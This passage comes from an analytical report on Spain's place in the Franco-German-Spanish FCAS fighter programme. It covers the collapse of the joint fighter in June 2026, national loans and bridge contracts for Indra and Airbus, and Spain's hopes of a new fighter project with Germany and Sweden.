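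For Spanish industry, the division of labour in that last campaign may be as important as the flights. SATNUS, which is owned by three Spanish firms, led the development of the software, working with Airbus's German arm and MBDA. Airbus remained in charge of the pillar, but the software was one of its central technologies. When the partners dropped the fighter in June, Janes (2026) reported that joint work on the remote carriers would continue. SATNUS still had a place in the programme, but its aircraft no longer had a joint fighter to accompany.

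## Spain's say when the joint fighter was dropped

The joint fighter failed because of a quarrel between Dassault and Airbus in the fighter pillar, where Indra had little influence. In *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, Sprenger (2026) blames the collapse on years of squabbling over leadership and intellectual property.

### The quarrel over the fighter pillar

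Dassault wanted more power to make decisions about the aircraft and argued that the existing management structure could cause delays, according to Zona Militar. A lead company that needs its partners' consent for every important choice will struggle to keep to a timetable, but partners who give up their right to consent may end up making parts for someone else's design. Sharing intellectual property was also a problem, because anything Airbus learned from Dassault on this fighter could help it compete with Dassault on the next one.

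By July 2025 the companies' shares of the work were also in dispute. Reuters' *Germany plans to buy additional 15 F-35 fighter jets, Politico reports* (2025) mentions a report that France now wanted 80%, which would have overturned the agreed division of tasks. Ara attributes the same aim to Dassault. An equal split of the fighter among the three countries would have given Airbus's German and Spanish arms two thirds of the work. With 80% going to France, they would have shared the remaining fifth, leaving perhaps a tenth for Spain.

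The governments also wanted somewhat different aircraft. France proposed a 15-tonne fighter that could operate from aircraft carriers, while Germany preferred an 18-tonne one designed for air superiority. French officials objected that the heavier model would need a more powerful engine, which could delay the programme. Zona Militar reports that Spain supported Germany's positions, although in 2019 it had accepted the French requirement for carrier landings.

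Indra's appointment had not changed the balance in the fighter pillar. The Spanish government had kept Airbus from holding two of the three coordinators' posts, but Airbus still held two of the three national places on the fighter. Dassault therefore faced one rival group with two countries' shares, as it would have if Airbus had coordinated for Spain. AFP described Airbus as the representative of both Germany and Spain, which was nearly true of the fighter but wrong for the programme as a whole, where Indra coordinated for Spain.

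France also had an alternative that Spain lacked. A French official told reporters in 2025 that there was "no cause for concern" if the talks failed, because France could build a fighter on its own. BNN Bloomberg's *Airbus leans towards Saab as Franco German fighter unravels* (2026) describes Dassault as the only European company to have developed a fighter from scratch with domestic engines, but adds that French public finances are strained. As coordinator, Indra could put Spain's case to Dassault but could not threaten to build the aircraft elsewhere.

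Spain's government tried to influence the outcome. Robles urged the three countries in August 2025 to keep cooperating closely, and Sánchez later asked for the project to be unblocked "once and for all". Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said in 2025 that "we are both speaking with the French government", according to TWZ's *Germany Considers Split From France On Next Generation Fighter*. He apparently meant himself and Sánchez. If so, Spain's most visible role in the dispute was as Germany's ally, through its government rather than Indra.

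### The decision of 8 June 2026

On Monday 8 June 2026, France and Germany agreed to give up the joint fighter. A German official told AFP that Merz and French President Emmanuel Macron had reached a "shared assessment" that the companies would not be able to build it together (Space War, *Spain says end of joint fighter jet project 'worrying for Europe'*). Two German officials told Reuters that development of the drones and the data network would continue (*Airbus, Indra, others offer Spain alternative to FCAS fighter jet project*).

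These officials described a decision that two leaders made about two companies. Spain was a full partner and was paying a third of the cost, but nobody mentioned Sánchez agreeing to the decision or attending the conversation.

Robles responded the next day. She called the news "very worrying for Europe" and for its strategic autonomy, and complained that "industrial interests have been prioritised over Europe's security and defence interests". In the remarks that AFP and Reuters quoted, she criticised the companies but did not accuse Paris or Berlin of leaving Spain out.

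Unnamed sources in the Spanish defence industry told Ara that neither Paris nor Berlin had informed Sánchez's government that they were ending the project, and that Spain, and Indra in particular, had "never been at the negotiating table". Others in the sector told the newspaper that the Spanish government had been lobbying behind the scenes.

The claim that Madrid was not told fits the German accounts, but it comes from anonymous sources in an industry that had just lost a large programme. "Never at the negotiating table" is too sweeping if it refers to FCAS as a whole, since Indra had signed the main contracts alongside Dassault and Airbus and led the sensors pillar. It is much more plausible if it refers only to the talks about the fighter. Indra declined to comment to Ara, and the ministry does not appear to have responded publicly.

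SEPI asked Indra to analyse the effects of the failure. SEPI's president, Belén Gualda, promised in Congress that the analysis would be immediate. Indra's shares fell 4.2% on the Tuesday.

The decision to continue the drones and the network was better news for Spain, since SATNUS led the Spanish work on the drones and Indra led it on the network. Fernández (2026) reported in *Espanya continuarà creant un núvol de combat aeri* that Spain would go on developing a combat cloud. But Arias Borque (2026) wrote in *Las empresas españolas del FCAS urgen a Defensa* that the future of both projects was uncertain. Indra also had sensors to develop for the fighter, so dropping the fighter affected it as well as Airbus Spain and ITP Aero.

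### National money for Indra and Airbus

Spain had started to finance its own work before the break. In 2025 the industry ministry announced €350 million for Indra and a temporary joint venture between Indra and Airbus. Zona Militar, citing the official gazette, describes all of it as loans.

Indra was to receive €270 million for what the government called the national technology contract of the NGWS, to develop the skills and technology Spain would need for the future system. The joint venture was to receive €80 million for a national phase of FCAS, covering studies and demonstrations of collaborative combat, in which several aircraft share information and tasks. The ministry planned to pay €278 million, nearly four fifths of the total, in 2025, when France and Germany were openly disagreeing over the fighter. It planned to pay the rest in installments of €18 million a year from 2026 to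 2029.

The €270 million loan is probably for SIAGEN (Sistema Integral Aéreo de Última Generación), because the €80 million loan matches the name and purpose of "FCAS Nacional". Airbus Defence and Space, GMV, Grupo Oesia, Indra, ITP Aero and Sener list SIAGEN and FCAS Nacional as separate programmes launched under the same 2025 plan.

Arias Borque writes that the defence ministry finances SIAGEN, while the loans come from the industry ministry. Both can be true if the defence ministry pays for the work and Indra uses that income to repay its loan.

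The national programmes gave Indra a stronger position at home than it had in FCAS, where it represented companies that had their own agreements with the ministry and often worked for a foreign pillar leader. In SIAGEN it is again the coordinator, and if the €270 million is for that programme, it is also the borrower. This worsens the old conflict of interest, because companies that want part of the work may have to get it from Indra. They have not complained publicly. In June 2026 all six praised their agreement on SIAGEN as proof that Spain could coordinate its main companies and present a united front to its partners.

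The €80 million joint venture was small for Airbus, but it meant working with Indra, which Airbus had once tried to replace. The two companies were to share a contract to work out how Spain would use the system.

### The six companies' declaration

On 11 June, three days after the decision, the companies signed their joint declaration at TEDAE's headquarters. Parts of the text seem to have been written before the decision. The signatories still describe the three-country project as at risk of "prolonged paralysis" and say they have been waiting more than a year to learn whether it will continue.

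Their most urgent request was for new contracts to follow Phase 1B. SIAGEN would preserve some of the industry's skills, especially during 2026, but they warned that Spain could still lose ground to foreign competitors. They also wanted the authorities to confirm what the air force would require of the new system, which they hoped to have in service from about 2040. They proposed keeping or increasing the level of participation Spain had reached in the joint programme.

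The companies left the choice of partners to the defence ministry and did not propose that Spain build a fighter alone. They declared their commitment to FCAS and said they did not want to replace or fragment the cooperation, but they also offered to work with other European countries. Sprenger points out that this offer left room for joining the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the fighter project of Britain, Italy and Japan, or for bringing in Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter.

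The declaration lists Indra as national industrial coordinator of both the NGWS and SIAGEN. Indra keeps its existing roles in the pillars, including the international lead on sensors.

The entry for Airbus says that the company "heads" the development of the fighter, but Dassault led that pillar. ITP Aero says it is ready to lead work on the engine, which Safran and MTU had led jointly. Without the French companies, a new fighter might offer Spanish industry larger roles than the old one did.

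Airbus Spain signed a text naming Indra as coordinator, seven years after Airbus had objected to the appointment. This was a small concession, because Airbus Spain needed the same ministry to pay for its engineers, and a public argument with Indra would have weakened both companies' case for new contracts.

The reasons for the dispute may have remained after the signature. On the same day, Airbus Defence and Space joined Autoflug, Diehl Defence, Hensoldt, Liebherr, MBDA Deutschland, MTU and Rohde & Schwarz in "Team Gen 6", a German group that made a similar appeal to Berlin. Airbus thus belonged to both national groups. If Spain and Germany built a fighter together, Airbus would again have interests on both sides, this time without Dassault to oppose it.

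### The bridge contracts

The ministry seems to have responded to the companies' main request within a month. On 8 July, *Defensa lanza un plan de transición de 1.000 millones para la industria* (Pita, 2026) reported a transition plan for 2027 to 2029. "Bridge contracts" worth more than €1 billion would allow Indra, Airbus and others to keep developing their technology while Spain looked for a new programme. The amount could rise, depending on what the industry needed and how long negotiations with European partners took.

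The evidence for this plan is weak. Pita's article appeared on LibreRed, a small news site, and relies on unnamed ministry sources. It also refers to a "possible" collapse of FCAS a month after France and Germany dropped the fighter. Until the ministry publishes contracts or a budget, the €1 billion is best read as an intention.

The amount is plausible, though, since it would keep Spain's spending at about the Phase 1B level for another three years. The money would now depend on Spain alone, so the ministry could in principle divide it without negotiating with France or Germany. Pita does not say how much each company would get.

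According to the same sources, the ministry's preferred way of using the results was an agreement with Germany to develop a sixth-generation fighter.

### Waiting for Germany

Spain had several options in June, at least in theory. Ara listed joining GCAP, working with Sweden or buying its Gripen, and buying future French aircraft. Some industry sources expected Spain to eventually consider the American F-35, which Sánchez was unlikely to accept. Robles said "there are alternatives" but stressed the need for joint European programmes. Fernández reported that her ministry had already been in contact with Sweden.

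The companies' declaration was an offer from industry, although Tageblatt's *Spanien bietet Deutschland Kampfjet-Allianz an* (2026) presented it as a Spanish offer of an alliance with Germany. In June 2026 the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said Germany could also buy more F-35s, join GCAP or support a project led by Airbus. He later ruled out a purely German fighter.

Spain's prospects improved on 22 October, when Politico reported on an internal paper in which German defence officials recommended developing the fighter with Sweden and Spain. Linnemann (2026) writes in *Schweden oder Briten* that the officials considered this "more advantageous and promising" than joining GCAP because the three countries had similar military requirements and were starting from comparable positions. The officials suggested a joint venture between Airbus and Saab, with the Gripen E as a stopgap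 until the new aircraft was ready.

German officials' doubts about joining the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) resembled Spain's difficulty when it entered FCAS. According to Libertad Digital's *Los funcionarios alemanes apuesta por crear un caza de sexta generación* (2026), they feared that Germany would join too late to win a substantial share of the work, because Britain, Italy and Japan had already divided much of it. They also doubted that German industry could work on equal terms with the British company BAE Systems. By then France had decided to build its own fighter.

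The paper was not a government decision, and Linnemann suggests that someone may have leaked it to improve Germany's bargaining position with the GCAP countries. Sweden had not firmly committed, and its planning was at an earlier stage. No one could guarantee that Airbus would get on better with Saab than it had with Dassault.

Euronews' *Airbus will Kampfflugzeug-Deal mit Großbritannien, Japan und Italien nach Rivalen-Aus* (2026) reported on 29 October that Airbus wanted a deal with the GCAP countries. Such a deal could suit Airbus and Germany without giving Spain a place. But GCAP was difficult to join. In November the Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister opposed an equal role for Germany and wanted it to be an observer, with no part in designing the aircraft. The Italian government denied this and called observer status a first step towards full membership.

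Pistorius said in early November that he would choose a direction by the end of March 2027. *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026) describes the alternatives as joining GCAP or starting a new European project, with Spain as an assumed partner and Sweden as a possible one. On 26 November, hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026) reported that the German government was still exploring both. Volker Mayer-Lay, who covers the air force for the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, favoured Spain and Sweden as partners and was open to including Canada.

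In early December 2026, Spain had influential supporters in Germany but apparently no agreement with Germany or Sweden. It was again waiting for a decision in Berlin.

Indra seems to have kept the coordinator's role, since the ministry has not announced a replacement. But that role is tied to the NGWS and SIAGEN, and a fighter built with Germany and Sweden would need new contracts. Under the German officials' reported proposal, Airbus and Saab would lead the industrial work. Spain's share of the airframe would presumably go through Airbus Spain, and Indra would have to negotiate a place for its sensors and network with Saab and with Airbus, which had wanted to be the coordinator itself.
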